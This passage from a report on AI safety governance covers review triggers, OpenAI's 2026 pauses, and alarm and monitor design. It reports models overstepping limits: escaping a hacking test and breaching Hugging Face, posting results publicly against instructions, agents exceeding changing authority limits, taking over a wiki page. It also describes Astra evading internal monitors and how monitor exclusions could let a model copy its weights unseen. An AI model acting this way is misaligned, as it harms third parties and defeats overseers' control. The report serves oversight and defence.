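| Next decision | Week 24, or earlier if the method appears in public or a vetted customer misuses the model |

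## Covering internal use, small updates and exemptions

In the example, the chief executive has held back the general release, but the vetted customers are still using the model. The company's engineers have probably been writing code with it for weeks, and testers have been running unfinished versions since week 8. If the only gate is at public launch, nobody has to approve any of this use. Nobody has to approve changes after the launch either, such as updating the model, connecting it to new tools or lifting the filters for a particular customer.

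Internal use is now extensive. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own) for every workday of human labour. Agents inside a company can also do harm outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that was mainly responsible, so a launch gate would not have applied to it.

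### What brings a change under review

A company can cover these other routes by naming triggers, which are observable events that start a review whether or not the team sees a risk. Each example below includes the objection a busy team is likely to raise.

| Route | Trigger | How a team might argue that it falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | A model above a set level of ability can run code or use tools | "This is an experiment, and we will never release it" |
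| Internal deployment | Anyone outside the team that built the model starts using it | "Only employees have access" |
| Minor update | Any change to the model, its standing instructions or its filters | "It barely differs from last week's version" |
| New feature on an approved model | The model can take new kinds of action, work for longer or read new sources | "The model has already passed" |
| Partner platform | Another company runs the model or its filters | "The partner is responsible for its own service" |
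| Customer exemption | Any customer gets weaker safeguards than the standard ones | "We know and trust this customer" |

Each of these arguments is partly true. An experiment, for example, is usually safer than a public launch. But the trigger only means that someone outside the team will look at the change, and that review can be short.

Vague triggers leave room for argument about when a rule applies. For models with High hacking ability, OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards against unauthorised actions by the model itself in "large-scale internal deployment". Only Critical models needed safeguards throughout development. A team testing a High model on a modest scale could have concluded that neither rule applied. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that text, praised the framework for addressing internal deployment but found that it generally didn't specify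 how sure the company had to be that safeguards worked. OpenAI's May 2026 legal framework covers internal use only "in some cases".

Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has used a more precise rule for when monitoring is required. If a model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier release, OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success) and all evaluations that involve tools. The rule also covers work that a team calls an experiment.

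Companies need a rule for which earlier version to compare a minor update with. Suppose a full review is due whenever a model's score on a test of dangerous ability rises by 5 points. A team that compares each version with the one before could ship ten updates, each adding 3 points, and gain 30 points without triggering a review. If the team instead compares each version with the last one that had a full review, the second update triggers a new review. Scores aren't enough, because a company may not test for every problem. OpenAI, for example, had no launch test for the flattery in its GPT-4o update. Someone should also try out each update by hand before it reaches the public.

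OpenAI's "dots" show why an approved model may need another review. These always-on agents run on GPT-6 Astra and launched 26 days after it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says they went through their own safeguards review, in which the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the company's leadership made the decision. In one test, dots worked through a chain of tasks while the limits of their authority often changed without notice. They overstepped those limits in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. OpenAI rated these breaches as moderate and found no severe ones. Testing the model on single tasks would not have revealed this increase.

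On partner platforms, the trigger should cover small tests, like the one Microsoft ran in India, as well as outdated filters. If a partner installs a filter repair three weeks after the developer makes it, attackers have three weeks to use a hole that the developer considers closed.

Past approvals can also identify changes that should trigger a new review. When OpenAI accepts a risk under its legal framework, staff document the foreseeable conditions under which their justification "may no longer hold". For example, if they approved an agent partly because it never works for more than an hour, a team that wants it to work for eight hours should have to seek approval again.

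### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and allowed limited internal use under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, disclosed that the model had then behaved in ways the company's tests had not covered. In one internal evaluation, the model posted its results on a public website, although OpenAI had told it to post them only on the company's messaging system. Outsiders competing on the same problem later used its approach.

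OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. Staff then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. By 20 July, limited access had been back for several weeks, so the pause came well before the post. OpenAI did not say when the pause happened or how long it lasted.

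OpenAI concluded that starting with limited, monitored use had worked. On the day it published that conclusion, its security staff connected an alert from the day before to the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that several models had been taking a hacking test. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards on its public products so that it could measure the models' full ability. It was already monitoring the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in this test.

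OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be generous, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

In late May, an internal team had already noticed models reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

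The Astra model, which OpenAI says played no part in the incident, raised a separate concern. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios wrote in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that this might be the first public case of a leading company slowing work on a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

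On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider set of pauses. Together with the earlier one and the updates that followed, they come to this:

| What OpenAI paused | When it resumed |
|---|---|
| Internal access to the long-running model | Several weeks before 20 July, with limits |
| Frontier models in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Case by case, under new controls |
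| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | After two weeks |
| Astra work that did not meet the stricter requirements | As each piece of work complied; a significant number were still paused on 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September |

The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident, though OpenAI did not publish its exact dates. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued. Forlini said this was the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety concerns.

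The new safeguards isolate models more strictly from the internet and from each other's work. Automated detectors check a running model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which can call in staff to stop the work. OpenAI said this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored, so it would add about $200,000 to a $1 million test. The company also reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. Experts consulted by Fortune estimated that the computing for the investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million.

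### Whether Astra was Critical, and how OpenAI cleared it

Press accounts in August differed from OpenAI's own on whether Astra had reached the Critical threshold. In its post of 18 August, OpenAI said that Astra "may meet" it. The same day, Forlini reported that the company had determined Astra presented a Critical risk, and TechSpot also described the model's abilities as critical. Forlini had attended or drawn on a briefing for reporters and may have heard something firmer than the post contained. Or the reports may have presented a precautionary decision to treat Astra as Critical as a finding that it was. OpenAI did not confirm the finding in its posts until 1 September.

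The 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI went ahead with the training and tests of Astra that met the stricter requirements. Under the framework, OpenAI also writes the standard that ends the halt. Its 1 September post named two dangers that the safeguards had to cover, attackers misusing the model and the model taking harmful action unprompted, but didn't say how much protection against either would be enough.

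Much of the published case for releasing Astra compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreak requests meant to get help with hacking, and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, with very hard tasks and tempting targets that were off limits. Without its production safeguards, Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. After a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient. The company released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning, and at first limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers.

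OpenAI published some of the evidence against its own case. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also classified Astra as Critical after its own experts had watched the model break into a hardened browser and operating system, although Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

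Astra models must now also pass tests of whether they behave as intended before staff can use them. They must then go through a period of restricted use before they become widely available as coding agents. This would subject a model to review even if OpenAI never planned to release it.

The events are stronger evidence that such a gate is worth having than that OpenAI has applied one well. The company stopped valuable work and accepted a lasting downside, but its largest pauses followed a break-in at another company. Almost all the detail comes from OpenAI, although METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, separately investigated the models' behaviour. In early September, Kahn reported evidence that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, an incident the company had not disclosed.

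### Reviewing changes in bulk

If every route triggers a safety review, a safety team could soon have more reviews than it can handle. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a year and a reviewer needs five hours for each. The reviews would take 5,000 hours, but three reviewers have about 4,500 between them, and some changes need far more time. The company can sort changes by risk and automate reviews for the lowest tier.

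| Tier | Examples | Review | Changes a year | Reviewers' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | New layout or help text, with the same model, tools and safeguards | Automated checks | 800 | 0 |
| Middle | A new tool, longer working time, or a retrained model with similar scores | One safety reviewer, 5 hours | 170 | 850 |
| High | Higher scores for dangerous abilities, or weaker safeguards | Full gate, 60 hours | 30 | 1,800 |

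This takes 2,650 hours and leaves 1,850 to spare. The main danger is that a risky change ends up in the low tier, where no person will see it. Suppose two of the 800 changes in that tier are risky. If reviewers check a random 5%, or 40 changes, they have about a 10% chance of finding at least one. Checking 240 raises the chance to 51% and takes 1,200 hours, which the team has available because it automated the rest.

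The sorting should rely on facts that software can read from the change itself, such as whether it gives the model a new tool, because a team that wants to launch will tend to describe its own work as low risk. The automated system can move a change up a tier, but only a safety reviewer should be able to move one down.

In May 2025, NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of the privacy and social risks of new features in its apps. Previously, human reviewers had to approve these changes. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch.

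A former Meta executive told NPR that launching more features faster, with less scrutiny, would increase risk. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, said most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions.

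Meta's reply describes a sensible tiered system, but its value depends on what the company counts as low risk. According to NPR, the documents showed that Meta was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Automated checks could handle the trivial changes in those areas. But a questionnaire is a poor way to identify the more serious ones, because it relies on a product team that may not be trained to recognise the danger.

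### Releases without safety documents

A team can also argue that a release is too minor or too early to need a published safety report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, its usual report on a model's safety tests. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate card. The model may well have posed no new catastrophic risk, but developers about to build products on it also had reason to care about ordinary failures.

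Google made a different argument that spring. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March and published a model card, its equivalent document, about three weeks later. In the meantime, it told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental and had already tested the model for safety. Calling the release experimental would be a better reason for delaying the card if only a small group of volunteers could use the model.

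A company that publishes its report late may still have tested on time, but outsiders can't tell, and they can't object before the launch if they have nothing to read. For a small release, a one-page note would be enough, listing the last version with a full report, the changes since then, and the tests staff repeated.

OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra. It added appendices to the Astra card for two related models and for dots rather than writing new cards, and it published the dots appendix the day dots launched. The card also has a dated log of changes, which includes a correction OpenAI made to Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after publishing them.

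### Exemptions that expire

An exemption is recorded permission for a team, customer or product to depart from a safety requirement. Vaccine researchers may need answers that a weapons filter blocks, and security staff may need a model that will attack their own systems. OpenAI handles the second case through its Daybreak Blue programme, which gives approved users fewer refusals for authorised defensive work. OpenAI's risk analysis includes stolen accounts and trusted customers who go beyond the approved purpose, so vetting a customer once isn't enough.

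Exemptions pile up if they have no expiry date. A company that grants ten a month and never ends any has 240 after two years. If each one lapses after six months and the company renews half of them each time, it has about 112. If each exempt account has a 1% chance a year of being accessed by someone who shouldn't have it, the company should expect 2.4 such cases a year with 240 exemptions and 1.1 with 112. Many of the exemptions that lapse will belong to finished projects, so those customers lose nothing when they end.

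Each exemption also needs a named owner, who must request any renewal. If the owner changes jobs and nobody takes over, the exemption should end on its expiry date. The owner should record which requirement the exemption lifts, why, and what protection takes its place.

OpenAI's hacking tests in July show why the replacement matters. The testers had a good reason to switch off the production safeguards, because refusals would have hidden how well the models could attack, so the tests in effect had an exemption. But they relied heavily on the controls that isolated the models, and when those failed, the monitoring that could have caught the problem was not running. If someone had needed to fill in the "replacement protection" line before the tests began, they might have noticed that the monitoring was missing.

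Leadership should see the number of exemptions every month, broken down by requirement and by team. If 40 of 50 exemptions concern the same filter, the filter probably blocks too much legitimate work, and fixing it would help more than granting another exemption. If most come from one product team, that team may be using exemptions to avoid the gate.

Having to explain exemptions in a published report makes a company somewhat more careful about granting them, as Karnofsky found at Anthropic. This works less well for exemptions so small that nobody expects to mention them, and a company can grant hundreds of those. The report should therefore include the total number of exemptions and the number renewed more than once.

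## Setting alarms so that people keep responding

A company that reviews internal runs, small updates and exemptions as well as launches will get many more warnings, most of them not serious. In the Anthropic founders' conversation, Dario Amodei argued that needless warnings make people less safe. If a building's fire alarm goes off every week, he said, "that's a really unsafe building", because people will ignore it when there is a real fire. He credited the RSP with keeping staff from worrying about "every last little thing under the sun".

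The argument assumes that people who hear many false alarms respond less to real ones. Researchers have tested this in hospitals, in computer security and among people who receive tornado warnings, and they disagree about how large the effect is. People who would rather not hear an alarm just before a launch also have a motive to make this argument.

### How often an alarm is right

A false alarm is a warning that sounds when there is no problem, and a missed alarm is a real problem that sets off no warning. An alarm's sensitivity is the share of real problems that set it off, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. When someone hears the alarm, the chance that the problem is real depends on both rates and on how common real problems are.

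Suppose a company runs 200 safety checks a year, and four of them conceal a real problem. It can choose between two invented alarms:

| | Sensitive alarm | Quieter alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 1% |
| Real problems that set it off | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| False alarms | 19.6 | 2.0 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 16% | 59% |
| Share of alarms that staff investigate properly | 50% | 95% |
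| Real problems that staff find | 45% | 66.5% |

The sensitive alarm is wrong about only one harmless case in ten, but there are 196 harmless cases, so it raises about 20 false alarms, far more than the number of real ones. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson described this problem, the base-rate fallacy, for systems that detect network intruders. More than two decades later, it remains a main cause of alert fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings after many have proved false or unimportant, according to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026).

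In this example, staff find more problems with the quieter alarm only because they investigate a larger share of its warnings. If they investigated more than 74% of the sensitive alarm's warnings, they would find more problems with the sensitive alarm.

### A second test before the alarm sounds

The company can also keep the sensitive alarm as a cheap screen and run a slower, more careful test on the cases it flags. Staff hear an alarm only if both tests flag the case. Suppose the second test detects 95% of the real problems that reach it and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless cases. Together the tests catch 85.5% of the real problems and let through about two false alarms a year, so about 64% of the alarms staff hear are real. If staff investigate 95% of these alarms, they find 81% of the real problems, more than with either alarm alone. The second test can be expensive because it runs on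 about 23 cases instead of 200.

This result depends on the two tests making independent errors. If both are language models that react to the names of dangerous bacteria, a student's essay on the history of anthrax may set off both. If the second test wrongly flags 60% of the screen's false alarms instead of 10%, staff get about 12 false alarms a year, and only 23% of all alarms are real.

Shared blind spots do more damage when a company runs both tests on every case and sounds the alarm if either one flags it. If the tests' errors are independent, a test that catches 90% of real problems and one that catches 95% together miss only 0.5%. If the second test misses only problems that the first also misses, the pair misses 5%. A second test is therefore more useful if it draws on different information, such as the customer's earlier requests, than if it rereads the same sentence.

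Layered alarms have worked in practice. Roelofs et al. (2024) added a layer that combined many weak security alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees. The layer detected all 592 attacks in their data and raised only two false alarms. A test like this counts only attacks that somebody has identified, so it can't show how many went unnoticed.

### Whether people stop responding

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, high doses and drugs that interact badly, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. These rates don't necessarily show alert fatigue, though people often cite them as proof of it. In the studies that checked, reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the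 overrides appropriate. Common reasons for overriding an alert were that the doctor would monitor the patient, or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

A high override rate can therefore be less worrying than a lower one. In one of the studies, staff in intensive care overrode 93% of dose alerts, and reviewers agreed with 88.8% of those decisions, so the staff wrongly dismissed about 10% of all alerts. In another, doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about doses for patients with weak kidneys, but reviewers agreed with only 29.4% of the overrides. Those doctors wrongly dismissed about 55% of the alerts. Five of the 23 studies looked at harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm from drugs.

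*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of the research, found negative effects from alarms on wearable monitors in 30 studies, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in four. Staff in some hospitals switched the alarms off. The count doesn't measure how large the effects were, but it suggests that the problem is not limited to prescribing software.

About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by the economists Simmons and Sutter, compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado follows). With other factors held constant, areas with a ratio one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, had 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The data could not show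 whether people had ignored the warnings.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of severe weather in their area about what they had done in response. Residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to have sheltered or taken other precautions. But respondents had little idea how often warnings were false. Almost 65% rated the frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. The researchers urged "significant caution" in interpreting the link between false alarms and people's responses.

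That caution was justified. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four surveys with a total of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether residents said they had taken precautions. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had. The surveys relied on people's own recollections, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where no tornado had followed any warning in the five-year record, so the surveys may have missed a modest effect. Still, people in both studies didn't know how often the warnings were false, so the familiar explanation that people keep count and lose trust can't be complete.

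*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), a laboratory study of security alerts, also found a mixed result. Fifty-two volunteers, mostly recruited through computing courses and mailing lists, played junior security analysts. Each judged 50 alarms about logins from two distant cities and decided which to pass to a senior colleague. Half of the alarms were false for one group, compared with 86% for the other.

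| Median result | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms passed on | 83% | 86% |
| Share of passed-on alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Time to finish | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The group with more false alarms did not miss significantly more real ones. It worked more slowly and passed on many more false alarms, which would have taken up the senior colleague's time. One member of this group admitted escalating doubtful cases "so that a threat would not go unnoticed". However, the session took about an hour, and no participant had been doing the job for months. The researchers note that people in an earlier experiment missed more malicious emails only when 99% of the warnings were false.

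These studies support Amodei's concern, but they don't show that every extra false alarm makes people less safe. The effect seems to depend on how high the false-alarm rate is, how long people are exposed to it, and how burdensome it is to respond.

### Disbelief and overload

People may ignore an alarm because they don't believe it, or because they have too many alarms to deal with. A company needs to know which problem it has, since fixing one may not help with the other.

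In earlier laboratory work cited in the controlled experiment's report, people who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time obeyed it about that often. If staff treated the invented alarms this way, they would find only 14% of the real problems with the sensitive alarm, 41% with the quieter one and 54% with the two-stage one. In the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician described the end point of this disbelief: "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". A survey about tiredness would not have detected this clinician's disbelief in the alerts.

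The best evidence on overload comes from Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They studied 112 clinicians in and around New York who, over three and a half years, received more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw did not affect acceptance.

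The researchers also followed six new reminders after their launch to see whether clinicians gradually lost interest, and acceptance did not decline. They cite another study in which acceptance of alerts asking doctors to recruit patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Clinicians in their own data who got more drug alerts also accepted more of the reminders, which is puzzling. This was not an experiment, so those clinicians may have differed in other ways.

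Computer security teams can receive far more alerts than people could handle. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million alerts from the security team at an American supercomputing centre. The team had nine members and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. At one minute per alert, each member would have needed 44 hours to get through even the quietest day's alerts. From 2020, software handled some alerts automatically.

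Only 0.01% of the alerts related to successful attacks, but most of the rest were not mistakes. At least 27% came from attacks that failed, and 49% were "benign triggers", which correctly detect something the organisation has a good reason to allow. Security staff interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) described the same pattern. For example, an alert may correctly report an outdated version of Java that the company keeps because an old system needs it. A more accurate detector would keep reporting it unless the software also had a record that the company had accepted the risk.

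A company can restore belief in an alarm by making it more accurate, showing the evidence behind each warning and telling staff how earlier ones turned out. It can relieve overload by merging repeated alerts, adding reviewers or sorting alerts into tiers so that only the most serious interrupt people. Tiers have shown promise in hospitals, but only in single-site studies, according to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a research review. A company can tell the two problems apart by comparing how staff respond in weeks with many alerts and weeks with few. If staff respond well only in quiet weeks, they are probably overloaded. If they ignore alerts even in quiet weeks, more reviewers won't help.

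### Alarms inside an AI company

The base-rate problem is severe for filters that block dangerous requests. Suppose a model handles 10 million exchanges a day, and ten of them are attempts to get help with a weapon. A filter that catches 95% of those attempts and wrongly blocks 0.1% of everything else will block nine or ten dangerous exchanges a day and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 1,000 of its blocks will be justified.

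A filter keeps working even if people stop trusting it, but its false alarms prevent biology students and vaccine researchers from getting answers. Some of them complain, ask for exemptions or move to a competitor. The company then comes under pressure to loosen the filter at the risk of making it easier to get past, a trade-off that Anthropic accepted with Claude Opus 4.

Fatigue returns if staff have to review the blocked exchanges, because 10,000 a day at two minutes each would take 333 hours. Suppose a second model reads the whole conversation, recognises 90% of the real attempts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless exchanges. Staff would then have about 109 cases a day to read, which would take less than four hours, and about 8% of them would be real attempts. The company could also let the second model release the answers it judges harmless, so that only about 100 legitimate exchanges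 a day stay blocked. But the number of dangerous requests that get through would then rise from an average of one every two days to about three. For weapons, the company might reasonably leave the blocks in place and use the second model only to sort the cases for staff.

A capability threshold is an alarm for the whole company, but a false one is much harder to identify than a false fire alarm, where a crew can look for a fire. Months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic was still unsure whether its models needed it, so staff can't learn from experience how far to trust the next such warning. Outsiders have the same difficulty. Holden Karnofsky argued that if Anthropic had paused alone on evidence this ambiguous, most people would have seen it as crying wolf.

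Google makes false alarms less disruptive by setting its alert thresholds below the levels of ability it considers critical, which creates a safety buffer. According to a comparison of company policies by the Future of Life Institute, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with hacking but not the critical level. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. If the model's abilities had then levelled off, Google would have lost some staff time but would not have delayed a launch. An early alert like this can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, provided that staff do the extra work each time.

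Staff who monitor AI agents inside a company face the problem most like that of security teams. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue despite an alert. Alahmadi and colleagues describe a similar case at the retailer Target in 2013. A new $1.6 million detection system spotted malware that was stealing customers' card details. The security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where staff took no action. Security staff had also switched off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically.

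In both cases the detector worked but the response failed, which doesn't by itself prove alert fatigue. The on-call staff at OpenAI may have seen hundreds of similar alerts that month, or they may have seen one and misjudged it. Too many alerts would call for fewer or better ones, while a misjudgment would call for training or a stricter rule about when to stop.

Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that a useful alarm should be reliable, explainable, analytical, contextual and transferable. If an alert reads only "unusual network activity", the person on call has to find out what happened. From a better alert, they would learn that a model in a hacking test had contacted an outside server, that its instructions forbade this, that another team had reported the same behaviour in May, and that two of the last five such alerts had been real. They could then decide what to do in a minute, and would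 have more reason to believe the alert.

OpenAI's new layered monitoring should reduce the number of alerts that reach people. But anything the first detectors miss never reaches the more powerful systems behind them. OpenAI could estimate how much they miss by sending those systems a random sample of the activity that the first detectors passed as harmless.

### When avoiding false alarms becomes an excuse for silence

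People can count false alarms and are annoyed by them, but they don't notice missed alarms until something goes wrong. Managers who respond to complaints will therefore tend to make alarms less sensitive. A manager who wants to protect a launch has even more reason to do this, and can cite Amodei's fire alarm. The supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied had millions of alerts, yet four of the 11 successful attacks they examined could not be detected from the network alerts.

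Tornado forecasters have had to choose between more false alarms and more missed storms. In 2011, almost 80% of the warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false, and the forecaster James Spann told The Christian Science Monitor that he had no doubt this had killed people (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*). The National Weather Service then put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms. Lim and colleagues note that the false-alarm ratio has fallen since 2012, but that forecasters also detect a smaller share of tornadoes and give less notice. Simmons and Sutter's estimates suggest that the Service couldn't reduce casualties simply by trading one kind of error for the other.

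Silencing alarms one at a time can also leave gaps that nobody planned. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, examined nine years of changes to a large public collection of rules for detecting attacks on computers. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, such as "ignore this backup program". The maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and about 87% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection covering a particular kind of attack.

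Each exclusion may have made sense when someone added it, but an attacker without special access could exploit 64% of those based on a file's location or name by choosing the right filename. An AI company could make the same mistake. If it excludes all uploads to the backup server from monitoring because they cause so many false alarms, the monitor will also miss a model copying its own weights there.

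A company can often reduce unnecessary alarms without losing coverage. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of rules for detecting network intrusions, found that rules caused much more unnecessary work if they relied on indirect signs of an attack, repeated alerts without limit or didn't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. When a security team applied better design principles, its workload fell and coverage stayed the same. An AI company should try such improvements before it raises an alarm's threshold.

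If the company still wants the alarm to go off less often, it can keep the old setting running in the background for a few months and have someone outside the product team review the alerts staff would no longer get. Exclusions should expire, as exemptions do. Whoever proposes the change should also show that staff are responding less, since the research doesn't justify assuming it.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs of both errors

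As with starting safeguards early, raising an alarm is worthwhile once the chance of a real problem passes a break-even point of F/(F + M), where F is the cost of responding to a false alarm and M is the harm that responding to a real problem would prevent. For example, if an investigation costs $20,000 and would prevent $2 million of harm if the problem is real, the company should raise the alarm whenever the chance of a real problem is above about 1%.

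Fatigue adds to F, the cost of a false alarm. In the first example, the sensitive alarm produced about 18 more false alarms a year than the quieter one, and the share of alarms that staff investigated fell from 95% to 50%. That is a drop of about 2.5 points per extra false alarm. With 3.6 real alarms a year at $2 million each, a 2.5-point drop costs about $180,000. This raises F to $200,000 and the threshold to about 9%.

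The company should apply this threshold to the extra alarms that a more sensitive setting would add, because the average across all alarms can mislead. About 16% of the sensitive setting's alarms are real, which is above 9%. But compared with the quieter setting, it adds only 0.8 real alarms and 17.6 false ones, so just over 4% of the extra alarms are real. They aren't worth having if fatigue is as strong as in the example, but they are if there is no fatigue, because the threshold is then only 1%.

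Even when the stakes are higher, a very sensitive alarm isn't justified if staff become fatigued. If a missed problem cost $200 million instead of $2 million, the threshold would fall to about 0.01% without fatigue but only to about 8% with it, because every real alarm that tired staff ignored would also cost 100 times as much. For the most serious dangers, it is therefore worth spending a good deal to prevent fatigue so that the company can use a sensitive alarm.

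The threshold also depends on what the alarm asks people to do. These invented figures assume $2 million of preventable harm and leave out fatigue:

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Worthwhile if the chance of a real problem is above |
|---|---|---|
| Run a more careful automated test | $50 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Have one reviewer look for an hour | $200 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Have a small team investigate | $20,000 | 1% |
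| Stop the run or hold the release | $500,000 | 20% |

The first threshold can stay very low because an automated test doesn't get tired. The others should rise if staff begin to ignore alerts. To detect this, the company can track what the 2026 survey of security alert screening calls the uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. If that rate rises from 5% to 30% after engineers make a monitor more sensitive, the company may be finding fewer problems than it did with the old setting. Someone should also check a sample of the alerts that staff closed, because an alert dismissed in ten seconds still counts as investigated.

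## How commercial pressure weakens a gate

In the worked schedule, each week of delay costs $20 million. People who know that figure may go easy on a model without being told to. The figure can influence how they grade a test, how they read a requirement and when they decide to rewrite it. It can also make them slower to object when a colleague asks for another exception.

### Assessments that bend

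A company can lose months of revenue by declaring that a model has crossed a threshold, and it avoids any immediate loss by declaring otherwise. Under Anthropic's old policy, crossing one of the higher thresholds would have required protections that Holden Karnofsky thought the company couldn't build in time. In February 2026 he described "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He had felt this pressure himself, but he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions.

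Karnofsky was arguing for a policy with milder consequences, so his account of the pressure helped his case, and his claim that no calls were unreasonable reflected well on his employer. Even if he is right that every call was reasonable, the overall assessment could be biased. Suppose an assessment is decided by the majority of nine close calls. If each call is a toss-up, the model has a 50% chance of clearing the threshold. If pressure raises the chance of a favourable answer to 60% on each call, the model's chance rises to 73%, even though a reviewer could defend every answer.

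Commercial pressure is more likely to weaken a gate when the tests leave more to judgement. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

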